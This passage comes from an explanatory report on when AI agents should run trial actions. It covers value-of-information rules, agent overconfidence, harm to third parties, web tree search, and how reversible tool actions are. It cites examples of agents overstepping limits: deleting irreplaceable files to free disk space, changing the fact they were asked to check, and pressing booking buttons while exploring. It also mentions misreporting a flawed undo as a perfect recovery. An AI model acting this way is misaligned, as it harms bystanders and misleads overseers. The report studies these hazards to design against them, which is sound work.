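| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
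| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, both agents always tested something before running code, even when the penalty for a code run was half that for a test, though the trained agent tested less. With the probabilities, both sometimes ran code without testing first, and they did so more often when the penalty for running code was low. They also gave slightly fewer correct answers, as one would expect from agents that stop checking when the penalty for another check exceeds its likely benefit.

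The improvement was small, about 3.5% overall for the trained agent, and it was statistically reliable only where a code run cost no more than a test. A simple rule of using the probabilities and always trying code first did about as well as the trained agent, except when a code run cost four times as much as a test. In that case, always testing first did about as well. Someone who knows the costs in advance could therefore choose the right rule and skip the calculation, but an agent can't do that when some of its trials take a second of computing and others take up a stranger's afternoon.

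In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to the related choice of whether an agent should ask its user a question before acting. They built the calculation into the model's procedure rather than relying on the model to weigh the cost unprompted. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it might ask, it considers the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and averages the gains. It then asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the cost of asking, or stops asking if no question is worth the cost.

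The usual alternative is to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. In one experiment, the agent had to guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10, and a fixed level requires the same confidence for both. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives by hand for each setting.

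### When the probability is wrong

The calculation for the meeting assumed a 70% chance that nobody had measured. Agents tend to guess such numbers too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three frontier models of the time to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Estimates made before the work began are closer to what an agent considering a trial needs, and Gemini's averaged 99%.

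With the meeting's other numbers, an agent that is 99% sure of its plan values a trial at only 1.9 (a 1% chance of failure times a loss of 190), so it will hardly ever run one. But if the plan actually works 22% of the time, going ahead without a trial loses the institute 95 on average, while running a conclusive trial first would gain it 53 on average, before subtracting the trial's cost.

Overconfidence can also make a trial look too valuable. An agent that puts its plan's chance of success at 73%, just below the point where it would go ahead without testing, values the trial at 43.8. If the true chance is 35%, the trial is worth only 21. A hold that imposes a burden of 25 on other people would then seem worthwhile to the agent, even though the plan is too unlikely to succeed to justify it.

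The agent can still use the rule without knowing the exact probability, because it only needs to know which side of a boundary the probability lies on. In the meeting case, a conclusive trial that costs 25 is worth running for any *p* between about 42% and 87%. If every reasonable estimate falls inside that range, the trial is worth running whichever estimate is right. If some fall outside it, the agent has a reason to distrust its answer.

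The probabilities can be corrected, within limits. In the 2026 coding experiments, telling the model to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Adjusting the original estimates to fit known results reduced the gap to 0.01. Ding and colleagues similarly adjusted a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, reducing the gap from 0.618 to 0.029.

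An adjustment like this needs a record of similar tasks whose outcomes are known, and it doesn't help the agent tell a good plan from a bad one. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task that succeeded than to one that failed. Guessing would score 50%. On estimates made before the work began, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 62%, Claude Opus 4.5 64% and Gemini 3 Pro 53%. If an agent's estimates barely separate good plans from bad ones, correcting them will give almost every plan the same probability, so the rule will lead to the same decision almost every time.

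*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high under all three methods it compared, but was still useful for ranking cases. It attributes the overconfidence to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already chosen. This suggests getting the confidence estimate before the agent chooses a plan, or from a separate model.

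Training can improve the estimates directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched how each attempt turned out. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt at a task from a failed attempt at the same one. For the meeting, that would be like learning that venues of this kind are often unavailable, but little about this particular venue.

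A bad estimate can be worse than none. In the file-reading task, when Ding and colleagues gave the trained agent probabilities that put 95% on the wrong formats, its score fell from 0.269 to 0.203. With noisy probabilities, it scored 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 it scored with no estimates at all. Ding and colleagues nonetheless describe this as a smooth decline and say that noisy estimates still help.

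### Costs that fall on other people

In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, a test lowers the agent's score and affects nothing else. In those by Dong and colleagues, a question takes up the user's time, but the user also benefits from the answer. The lower score and the user's time are both versions of *c*. Neither set of experiments includes *h*, so neither shows whether an agent would hold back from a trial that has little downside for the agent but a large one for strangers.

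An agent trained to save its own costs has no incentive to save anyone else's unless the training counts them. Suppose the hold takes the institute's agent a second and costs other people 25. If the agent's score includes only *c*, the hold barely affects the score, and holds at ten other venues would barely affect it either.

Counting *h* is harder than counting *c*, because much of it may come from rare events. Most holds probably cost other people very little. Once in a while, though, a hold may displace something that can't move, such as a funeral gathering. Suppose that when this happens it costs the other group 5,000, and that other costs are small enough to ignore. The verdict on the trial then depends on how often it happens:

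| Chance that a hold does the large harm | Expected cost to others | Worth trying before a simulation (limit 42)? | Worth trying after one (limit 19.8)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 25 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | No | No |

An agent can't easily tell from experience which row it is in, because a clean record of 100 holds is plausible in all three. The probability that 100 holds pass without incident is 90% if the chance of harm per hold is 1 in 1,000, 61% if it is 1 in 200, and 37% if it is 1 in 100. The agent may also never hear about the harm, since the group that lost the date has no reason to write to it. Even if it does hear, the damage may be impossible to undo.

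An agent should calculate whether a trial is worthwhile using both its best guess for the rare event and a pessimistic estimate. If the trial looks worthwhile only with the best guess, the agent is relying on a number it has no good way of knowing.

### A price or a limit

The rule adds *h* to *c*, treating harm to other people as one more of the institute's expenses. Many people would object that those other people get nothing out of the meeting. A principal can reasonably spend its own money to gain 42, but it is less clear that it may take 25 from someone else to do so. The rule also allows more harm when the principal has more at stake. If every amount in the meeting case were ten times larger, the trial would be worth 420, and the rule would permit up to 420 of harm to the same strangers, who would be no better able to bear it. On this view, there should be a limit on harm to third parties,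 and the agent may not run a trial that exceeds it, whatever the answer is worth.

Howard largely took this side when the harm was serious. *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980) gives people a way to price small risks to their own lives, but Howard held that only the person at risk, or someone they had appointed, could ethically use it. He also held that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent. He proposed that a court be able to forbid anyone from imposing a risk of death above a set level unless they could show they had insurance to pay for the damage. The payment would depend on how the person at risk valued their own life, and Howard expected it to be much larger than the economic values then in use. He thought that under this system people would more often buy the consent of those they put at risk.

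Those who favor putting a price on harm can answer that a limit of zero forbids nearly everything, since even an email takes up someone's time. Howard accepted this and compared the problem to the line the law draws between a pat on the back and battery. The limit therefore has to be above zero, and the agent has to estimate *h* to know whether it has reached it, which still involves guesswork about rare events. Below the limit, the agent still needs a price to give it a reason to prefer a trial that takes five minutes of the venue's time to one that takes an hour.

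A limit on how much a trial may cost other people can also do harm if it ignores what they would lose without the trial. Suppose the institute has ruled out the hotel, so the agent will book the venue whether or not it can test the plan. If the booking collapses, the guests and the caterer lose 60 between them. With a 30% chance of failure, they lose 18 on average if the agent goes ahead untested. A conclusive trial that costs other people 10 would leave outsiders better off in total, but a limit of 5 would forbid it.

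That reply shows that the limit needs careful drafting, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the trial benefits the guests and harms the group that loses its date. It is better for the agent to first rule out trials whose likely harm to any one outsider exceeds a limit, however much they are worth to the principal, and then apply the value-of-information rule to the trials that remain. With a limit of 10, the agent would drop a hold whose likely harm to another group is 25, even though the answer is worth 42, and look for a less harmful way to ask.

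Payment can change the calculation for people who can agree to it. If the venue accepts a fee for holding the date, its cost moves from *h* to *c*, and the institute can decide whether the answer is worth the money. This is a small-scale case of Howard's purchased consent. The fee doesn't help the group that phones the same afternoon and hears that the hall is taken. The agent can't ask that group in advance because it doesn't know who they are, so only a limit on what the agent may do can protect them.

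## Kinds of trial action and the order to run them in

A hold is one way to find out whether the dates are free. The agent could also look for a calendar on the venue's website, fill in the booking form up to the last page, or write to the events office. These options differ in what they can reveal and how many people they disturb, so the agent should compare them before picking one.

### Seven ways to find out

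The options below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Dry runs and sandbox runs don't carry out the real step, so strictly speaking they are simulations. They are included because the agent has to choose between them and a real trial, and because they can have side effects too.

The least intrusive option is to read something the agent has permission to see, such as a public calendar, a price list or last year's contract. Reading misses anything that nobody recorded or that has changed since it was recorded. A website's owner may see the visit in a log, but usually nobody has to respond.

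If a tool offers a dry run, the agent can use it to preview a specific action. Terraform, a HashiCorp program that sets up servers and other computing resources to match a written description, has this feature. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the dry run reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make the two match, without making them. An agent can also request a result code (0 for no changes, 1 for an error, 2 for changes to make) so that it doesn't have to interpret the text.

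This preview uses current facts, which a language model's prediction may lack, but it can't show values that don't exist until the change happens. In the sample output in Grafana's *Run terraform plan*, for example, Terraform shows a new folder's title but marks its identifiers "known after apply". The preview can also go out of date if someone else changes the system before the agent acts. And because the command doesn't attempt the changes, the preview may not show that the agent's account lacks permission to make them.

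A dry run may also affect colleagues, because the plan command normally locks Terraform's record of the system while it runs. Another person's command may have to wait or may return an error. HashiCorp warns that a saved plan file will contain any sensitive data in plain text.

In a sandbox, the agent carries out the whole step and sees the result. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of agents that operate desktop and web software, describes an agent that had to make a chart with vertical columns in the spreadsheet program Calc. It set an option called Vertical to true, but Calc drew horizontal bars. A prediction based on the option's name would have been wrong. The revised instructions gave the correct setting and a fix for the chart's colours, and a second attempt in a fresh workspace passed all 26 final checks.

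A payment company's test mode is also a sandbox. The agent can submit a made-up card number to check that its request is in the right format, and no money moves. The agent won't learn whether the institute's bank would approve the deposit, because a sandbox contains only the data that someone put there. A copy of the venue's booking form might show which fields are compulsory, but it wouldn't include the venue's diary. Outsiders notice nothing as long as the sandbox really is isolated.

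An agent that needs to test the live system can make a small change and then undo it, such as adding a product to a shop's comparison list and removing it. Unlike a sandbox test, this shows whether the live site accepts the agent's account and input, though not whether it would accept a larger change, such as an order. Nobody else sees a private comparison list, but colleagues may read a test entry in a shared calendar before the agent deletes it.

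Trying the real action on a small scale reveals more. An agent that has to change fifty servers can change one and see whether it still works, though the people who depend on that server will notice if the change goes wrong. Terraform's *-target* option limits a change to selected resources and everything they depend on, so the change may be larger than the agent expects. HashiCorp recommends the option only in exceptional circumstances, because routine use can leave people confused about the true state of the system. A small trial also misses problems that appear only at scale.

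A cancellable hold tests whether the live system will reserve something, such as a date at a venue. It won't reveal decisions the system doesn't record, like whether the manager would allow an outside caterer. The venue and anyone else who wants the date may notice the hold, and the agent has to manage the obligation it creates.

Finally, the agent can ask a person. This can reveal plans, exceptions and preferences that no system contains, though the answer may be mistaken and the person may not be bound by it. Asking always draws attention, because someone has to read the message.

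| Kind of trial | Likeness to the real step | Cost to the principal | Can the agent undo it? | Who may be affected | What must be within scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Low | Very low | Nothing to undo | Usually nobody | Access to the source |
| Dry run | Moderate: current facts, but no change | Low | Nothing to undo, apart from locks and saved files | Colleagues using the same system | Read access to the system |
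| Sandbox | High for software, low for live facts | Low if a copy exists, high if not | Yes, by resetting the copy | Nobody, if the copy is isolated | Use of the copy and its data |
| Small change | High for that change | Low | Usually | Anyone who sees the change | Writing to the live system |
| Small-scale version | High, except for size | Part of the real cost | Depends on the action | Some of the people the full action would affect | The real action itself |
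| Cancellable hold | High for availability | Low, or a fee | The hold, but not its effects on others | The provider and other customers | Reserving in the principal's name |
| Enquiry | Low, but can reveal a decision | Waiting time | No | The person who answers | Contacting outsiders and sharing the details |

Scope can't be traded off against the other criteria. An agent can use more resources to run a more realistic trial, but it can't run a trial outside its scope just because the trial uses few resources.

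### The table and the meeting

Suppose the agent wants to know whether the hall is free and whether the institute may bring its own caterer. It should start by reading the website, which may have a calendar, and the terms of hire, which may have a rule about caterers. If the booking form shows availability before the final button, filling it in up to that point works much like a dry run. But if the site reserves the dates as soon as the agent enters them, the agent has placed a hold without meaning to.

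A sandbox would be little help, since the agent is unsure about the venue's diary and the manager's decision. Saving a draft event under the institute's account would show that the form accepts a two-day booking, but probably not that the hall is free. Booking the hall for five people for an hour would be worse, because it would take up a real slot without showing whether the venue would take 40 people for two days. The agent could later test the invitations on a small scale by sending one to a colleague at the institute to check that the links work.

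That leaves the hold and the enquiry, and the limit on harm to any one outsider rules out the hold. The agent can ask about the dates and the caterer in one short email, which would take a few minutes of the events office's time. The institute has already allowed the agent to write to venues. So the agent should choose the enquiry, even though the list puts it after the hold. The order of the list is a starting point, because a particular trial can be more or less intrusive than others of its kind.

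### Which trial goes first

Trying the cheapest option first is sensible only if it has a reasonable chance of settling the question. Suppose trial A costs *a* and settles the question with probability *p*, while trial B costs *b* and settles it with probability *q*. The costs include harm to other people, and one trial's chance of success doesn't depend on the other's. If the agent runs B only when A fails to settle the question, the expected cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*. In the opposite order, it is *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. Comparing the two shows that A should go first if

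*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

The agent should start with the trial that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of giving an answer. Suppose reading the website costs 1 and has a 30% chance of settling whether the dates are free, while sending an email costs 5 and has a 90% chance. If the agent runs the second trial only when the first fails, reading first costs 4.5 on average and emailing first costs 5.1. Now suppose the choice is between the email and building a copy of the booking form, which costs 4 and has a 5% chance of giving an answer. Building the copy first costs 8.75 on average, compared with 5.4 for emailing first, even though the copy itself costs less than the email.

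This rule assumes that running one trial doesn't affect the others. That is mostly true of reading and dry runs, but not of holds. Once the agent places a hold, the venue's calendar shows the dates as taken, and the agent may no longer be able to tell what it would have found without the hold. Researchers ran into a more general form of this problem when they let web agents search for a solution by acting.

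### Searching by acting and starting over

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built the first widely tested search of this kind for realistic websites. The agent keeps a tree of the pages it has reached and the actions that led to them, along with a list of pages to examine. At each decision, it searches as follows:

1. The agent takes the most promising page from the list and goes there.
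2. A language model scores the page on the same scale that WebDreamer uses for its predictions, and the agent averages 20 such scores.
3. If the score is high enough, or the agent has examined 20 pages, it returns to the best page it has found and stops searching.
4. Otherwise the model proposes up to five next actions. The agent carries out each one, adds the resulting pages to the list, and goes back to step 1.

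To move between branches, the agent resets the site and replays its actions, as the tree search tested against WebDreamer did. The browser's back button isn't enough, because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

Search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. In one task from the related VisualWebArena set, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. Without search, it added one, returned to the homepage and got confused, but with search, it tried other routes and found the second product.

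Trying an action helped only to the extent that the agent could judge the result. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search and 28.5% with search when the model judged each page once. Averaging 20 judgments per page raised this to 37.0%. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's judgments with the true result, the agent completed 43.5%.

The method assumes that the agent can undo everything. Suppose the agent places a hold and then, from the next page, compares three ways of arranging the catering. Each time it returns to that page, it repeats the steps that led there, including placing the hold. Resetting a self-hosted copy removes the old hold first, but on a live site the agent could end up with several holds.

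Koh and colleagues wrote that an agent on live sites would have to avoid destructive actions, such as placing an order. They suggested using a classifier to recognise such actions, hand-written rules for off-limits pages, or a world model to predict the results of actions. WebDreamer's one-step predictions use a world model this way.

When a sandbox is available, saving its state is more efficient than replaying actions. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a search that divides a long task into milestones. When an attempt passes the check for a milestone, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace and the agent's notes. Later attempts start from restored copies, each in its own isolated machine, so a failed attempt can't damage the saved state. In one example, the agent has updated a business record and prepared a report, and now has to export the report as a searchable PDF. Three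 attempts start from the same snapshot and only one succeeds, but none has to prepare the report again.

The last check in that example covers the PDF, the earlier record update and whether the source material is still intact. Checking this broadly is useful in any trial, because a successful export could hide damage to something else. But restoring a snapshot only reverses changes inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't bring back a report the agent had emailed to a client from the workspace.

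### Putting off what can't be undone

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, designed a tree search that doesn't rely on resetting the site. It separates temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu, from persistent state, such as records on the server and data stored in the browser. It then divides actions into four classes:

- Safe actions change only temporary state or move to another page. Scrolling and ticking a checkbox are examples.
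- Destructive actions change persistent state, for instance by submitting a form or deleting an item. Some of these can be reversed in practice, so the class is broader than irreversible actions.
- Terminating actions end the search because the agent thinks it has finished.
- Invalid actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

WebOperator's search goes through the following steps:

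1. A language model proposes up to three actions for the current page. It gets different information for each proposal, such as a longer history or examples from past tasks, so that the proposals vary.
2. The system rejects invalid actions and asks the model for replacements.
3. The model scores each remaining action against a checklist of sub-goals, without carrying it out. If two proposals amount to the same action, the system adds their scores together.
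4. The system guesses which actions are destructive and puts all the actions on a waiting list.
5. It generally chooses safe actions first and defers destructive ones. It also holds back terminating actions until it has seen enough of them.
6. If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the system finds its way back to that page.
7. It carries out the action and checks whether it was destructive. If so, it discards the old search tree and starts a new one from the current page.

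WebOperator scores its proposed actions first and carries out only the one it chooses, so it acts far less than the search by Koh and colleagues, which carries out every proposed action it adds to its search tree.

In step 4, the system guesses using simple rules. It treats links, scrolling and buttons with labels like "back", "search" or "refresh" as safe, and flags most other buttons, and pressing Enter in a text field, as possibly destructive. In step 7, it checks the requests the browser sent to the website. A GET request normally only retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand were destructive by this test.

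The system starts a new tree after a destructive action because the old one could be misleading. If the agent has just submitted a booking, the calendar page it saved earlier may no longer be accurate, and a plan that depends on it may fail. When the waiting list gets too long, the system keeps only the highest-scoring destructive action, because carrying it out will empty the list anyway. After a set number of destructive actions, the system prioritizes finishing the task, if it can, over taking another one.

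The published procedure seems to let a high-scoring destructive action run before safe ones when the waiting list exceeds its limit or contains more than one destructive action. Someone adapting the method for live sites would probably want to remove that exception.

To return to an earlier page, WebOperator first tries the route in a second browser tab. It opens the nearest page it can reliably reopen by URL, then repeats the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field. It compares each page with the version it saved and checks that the button or field it used before still exists, with the same label and similar surroundings. If anything important has changed, it closes the new tab and chooses another action. Otherwise, it continues in the new tab and closes the old one.

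### Where the guess fails

Flagging too many actions mostly slows the agent down, since it puts off harmless clicks. Missing a destructive action is worse, and the 37% figure doesn't measure how often this happens. Some misses are easy to predict from WebOperator's rules, which treat every action as safe if the user isn't logged in. This may work on sites where visitors can only read, but many venues accept enquiries and booking requests from anyone. An agent on such a venue's site would classify the "Request booking" button as safe and might press it while exploring.

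The check afterwards would probably catch the mistake, because submitting a form normally sends a POST request, but by then the events office would already have the booking request. The check can also be wrong, since some sites use POST for ordinary searches and badly built sites can change a record in response to a GET request. Dihan and colleagues call this check definitive, which is too strong for a rule based only on the type of request.

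They also describe rehearsing in a second tab as a reliable backup when the guess fails. The rehearsal does protect the agent's place in the original tab, but it can still affect the live site because both tabs use the same server. If both checks miss a destructive action, it stays in the saved route and the rehearsal may repeat it. For example, an agent could send a second booking request while returning to an earlier page.

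One of WebOperator's failures shows another problem with testing several things at once. The agent filled in the web address, title and text of a post on the copy of Reddit, submitted it, and got a general server error. The address field had caused the error, but nothing on the page indicated this, so the agent kept trying the same thing until it failed the task. On a live site, it would have made a new submission each time. An agent in this position should change one field at a time, preferably in a sandbox, or stop after a few attempts.

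Websites that change constantly are also difficult for this method. The saved pages rarely match, so every rehearsal may fail, and the agent then has to proceed one step at a time without going back.

### What deferring destructive actions achieved

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for the search by Koh and colleagues. Its completion rate rose with the step limit, from 24.4% at 5 steps to 42.7% at 10, 48.4% at 15 and 54.6% at 20. In about 40% of its successes, it went back at least once.

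Much of the difference from the earlier search had nothing to do with destructive actions. Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one after another on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, no search | 74 | 47.7% |
| Adding limits on available actions and a check for invalid ones | 83 | 53.5% |
| Adding several varied proposals, with duplicates merged | 85 | 54.8% |
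| Adding plain tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| Adding handling of destructive actions and direct jumps to saved pages | 80 | 51.6% |
| Adding the rules for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.7% |
| Adding rehearsal in a second tab | 93 | 60.0% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. Handling destructive actions brought no overall gain by itself, though the agent completed four more tasks on the forum and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so handling destructive actions can't explain the drop there. The largest gain from the search components came with the rules for choosing the next action, which favour safe actions but also decide when to stop. The two extra tasks completed with rehearsal could easily be due to chance.

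These scores count only completed tasks, so they can't show how many unwanted changes the safe-first order prevented. The case for that order is mainly theoretical. An agent that does its reading before it changes anything may find that it doesn't need the change, and it won't have to repeat the reading afterwards.

Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on 129 live-website tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark. It completed 82, while another agent, AgentOccam, completed 63. Most of these tasks involved finding information, for example on Wolfram Alpha, arXiv or Google. Only two used Booking.com and one used Amazon, so the test offers little evidence about how the agent behaves when a wrong click could cost someone money.

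### Choosing before acting

Newer agents have passed WebOperator's score by a wide margin. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% on the full WebArena set. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, the agent completed 80.4% and the people 78.2%. The comparison with WebOperator isn't exact, because three people checked every automatic score for cotomi Act and corrected wrongly marked successes and failures.

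The basic version of cotomi Act completed 74.4% of the full set. It tells the model in plain words what changed on the page after each action, and it uses broader actions, such as scrolling straight to an item. Oyamada and colleagues then had the agent propose several actions and choose one before acting, and had it split some tasks into parts. These additions raised the score to 75.7%. An agent that usually picks the right action the first time has less reason to try several and undo the wrong ones.

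Other recent results come from WebArena-Verified, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as a version of WebArena with audited tasks and reference answers and more consistent scoring. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.6-Luna agent that combined web search with a browser. It completed 74% of the 100 WebArena-Verified tasks they gave it.

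The best agents do less well on a broader set of sites. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the coding agents Codex, with GPT 6.1 Sol, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of tasks. *WebArena-Pro* uses 20 applications, more than earlier benchmarks of its kind. They are self-hosted because the pages and data on live sites change between runs. Self-hosting makes the results easier to reproduce, but it also means that an agent's mistakes don't reach real customers or venues.

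## Whether a trial can be undone

On a live site, where nobody can reset the server, the agent has to undo its own changes, if it can. Before running a trial, it needs to know what the trial will change and whether it can reverse those changes.

### Rules about what to leave alone

A planner that has to find out whether a file is readable, for example, can cheat by making it readable. Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) ruled this out in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* with a condition called hands-off, which, as Golden explains it, prohibits the agent from changing the fact in question. If the institute's agent had a hands-off condition on the venue's diary, it could read the diary or ask about it, but it couldn't place a hold, because that would turn a free date into a taken one.

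Hands-off protects only the fact the agent is asking about. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted to protect everything else the agent might damage. In one of their examples, a software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. In another, a robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on the highway.

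Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent gets its instructions, and W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ the states after each of its *n* actions. Under dont-disturb(*C*), if *C* is true of something in W₀, it must stay true of that thing in every later state, even if this prevents the agent from achieving its goal. Under restore(*C*), *C* may become false along the way but must be true of that thing again in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

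The institute could use dont-disturb for "the guest list is private" and restore for "the institute has no unused holds". The agent could then place holds while planning, as long as it released any unused ones by the end. It couldn't show the guest list to the caterer, even if the caterer refused to work without seeing it.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. If an effect would break a constraint, the planner may be able to prevent it or add a step that makes it harmless, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise, the planner must choose another action.

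With restore, the planner first finds a complete plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps, and gives up on any clean-up it can't achieve. Weld and Etzioni point out that if there are two ways to reach the goal and only one leaves a permanent mess, the planner may already have chosen the messy one. They hadn't seen this happen in practice, because most of the commands they worked with had an inverse. For a trial, though, the agent should work out the clean-up before choosing what to try, since ease of clean-up is one of the reasons to pick one trial over another.

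Their method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nobody else changes anything. An agent would rarely need a trial if the first two assumptions held. The third causes problems when the agent tries to reverse a change that someone else has since built on.

### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a test for whether an agent can restore things exactly. It has three requirements:

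1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history the agent can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of past changes may meet only the first requirement. A hold on the hall can meet the first two if the agent can see what was in the diary before and can release the hold itself, but it fails the third as soon as the venue turns another group away.

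Waghmare and Sufi then sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. They tested the tools in the table, and the meeting examples apply their definitions.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tool | In the meeting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading from a database | Reading the venue's calendar |
| R1, restorable | Meeting all three requirements | Saving a version of some files in Git | Editing a private budget after copying it |
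| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes Git is about to save | Giving up a date that only the manager can give back |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes it good | Overwriting rows in a database | Emailing the invitations |

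An action takes the class of its worst effect, and any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as separate from severity, so these classes don't measure harm. Sending content to an outsider is R4 even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, which puts the short email to the events office in the highest class. A hold that the agent can release would probably be in a lower class, yet the hold was the option that the limit on harm to outsiders ruled out. An agent that always picked the most reversible trial could therefore choose a hold over a harmless question.

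The classes also describe what happens when an action succeeds as requested, but an agent runs a trial when it isn't sure what will happen. For example, a booking form might take the deposit and then crash before it reserves the hall. It would be safer for the agent to rate each outcome it considers plausible and go by the worst rating.

Another gap is that incidental notifications don't affect a change's class. The class depends on whether the agent can reverse the change itself, so a test entry in a shared calendar could be R1 even if the calendar emails everyone in the office about it.

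### How many tools have an undo

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% were irreversible and 15% were restorable. These figures count tools rather than uses, so they don't show how often a working agent does something it can't undo.

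The ratings are drafts written with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so his review wasn't independent and can't establish which ratings are right.

The disagreements show where the definitions are hardest to apply. Of the 31 tools in R1, Sufi left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider would see the change (the second requirement) and who could reverse it (the third). An agent should check those two points before relying on a tool list that describes an action as restorable.

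Developers can also attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to their tools. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes and compared the classes with their own draft ratings for 481 tools. The classes and ratings differed for 118 of them. Ten tools with read-only hints were rated R4, and no combination of hints could express R2.

### When undoing destroys someone's work

The most useful experiments in *Can You Undo It?* tested what happens when an agent changes something, someone else makes a further change, and the agent then undoes its own. In the first set, the agent edited a text file. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the edit, using four versions of the file:

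| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps their work |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

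For every version of the file, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly, so it erased the work another person had done since the copy was saved.

Something similar happened in SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the agent deleted the table. The database then looked as it had at the start, but the row was gone, and an agent that only compared those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

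Undo failed differently in Git, which software teams use to keep successive versions of their files. The agent saved a version, a colleague saved another on top of it, and the agent then ran an undo command that steps back by one version. The command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so this mistake was easier to repair than the one in SQLite. The same command, which is the documented undo for a tool in R1, also failed during a merge, when it restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge.

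A safer undo checks for later changes first. After the agent overwrote a row in SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi reversed the change with a command that restored the old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The command did nothing if someone had since changed that row, but it still worked if they had changed a different one. Overwriting a row is irreversible by default (R4), but saving the old value and using this command made it reversible.

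Whether an undo works can also depend on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting. An agent that types a long enquiry into a venue's web form and closes the tab may therefore lose the text, even if it reopens the tab.

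All of this comes from a preprint in which researchers test their own scheme on small, made-up files. They chose cases likely to expose problems, so the results don't show how often undoing goes wrong. They also made the later changes one at a time, and never while the undo was running. But one counterexample is enough to show that an undo command can fail, and these are ordinary commands.

### Making good, and what is left over

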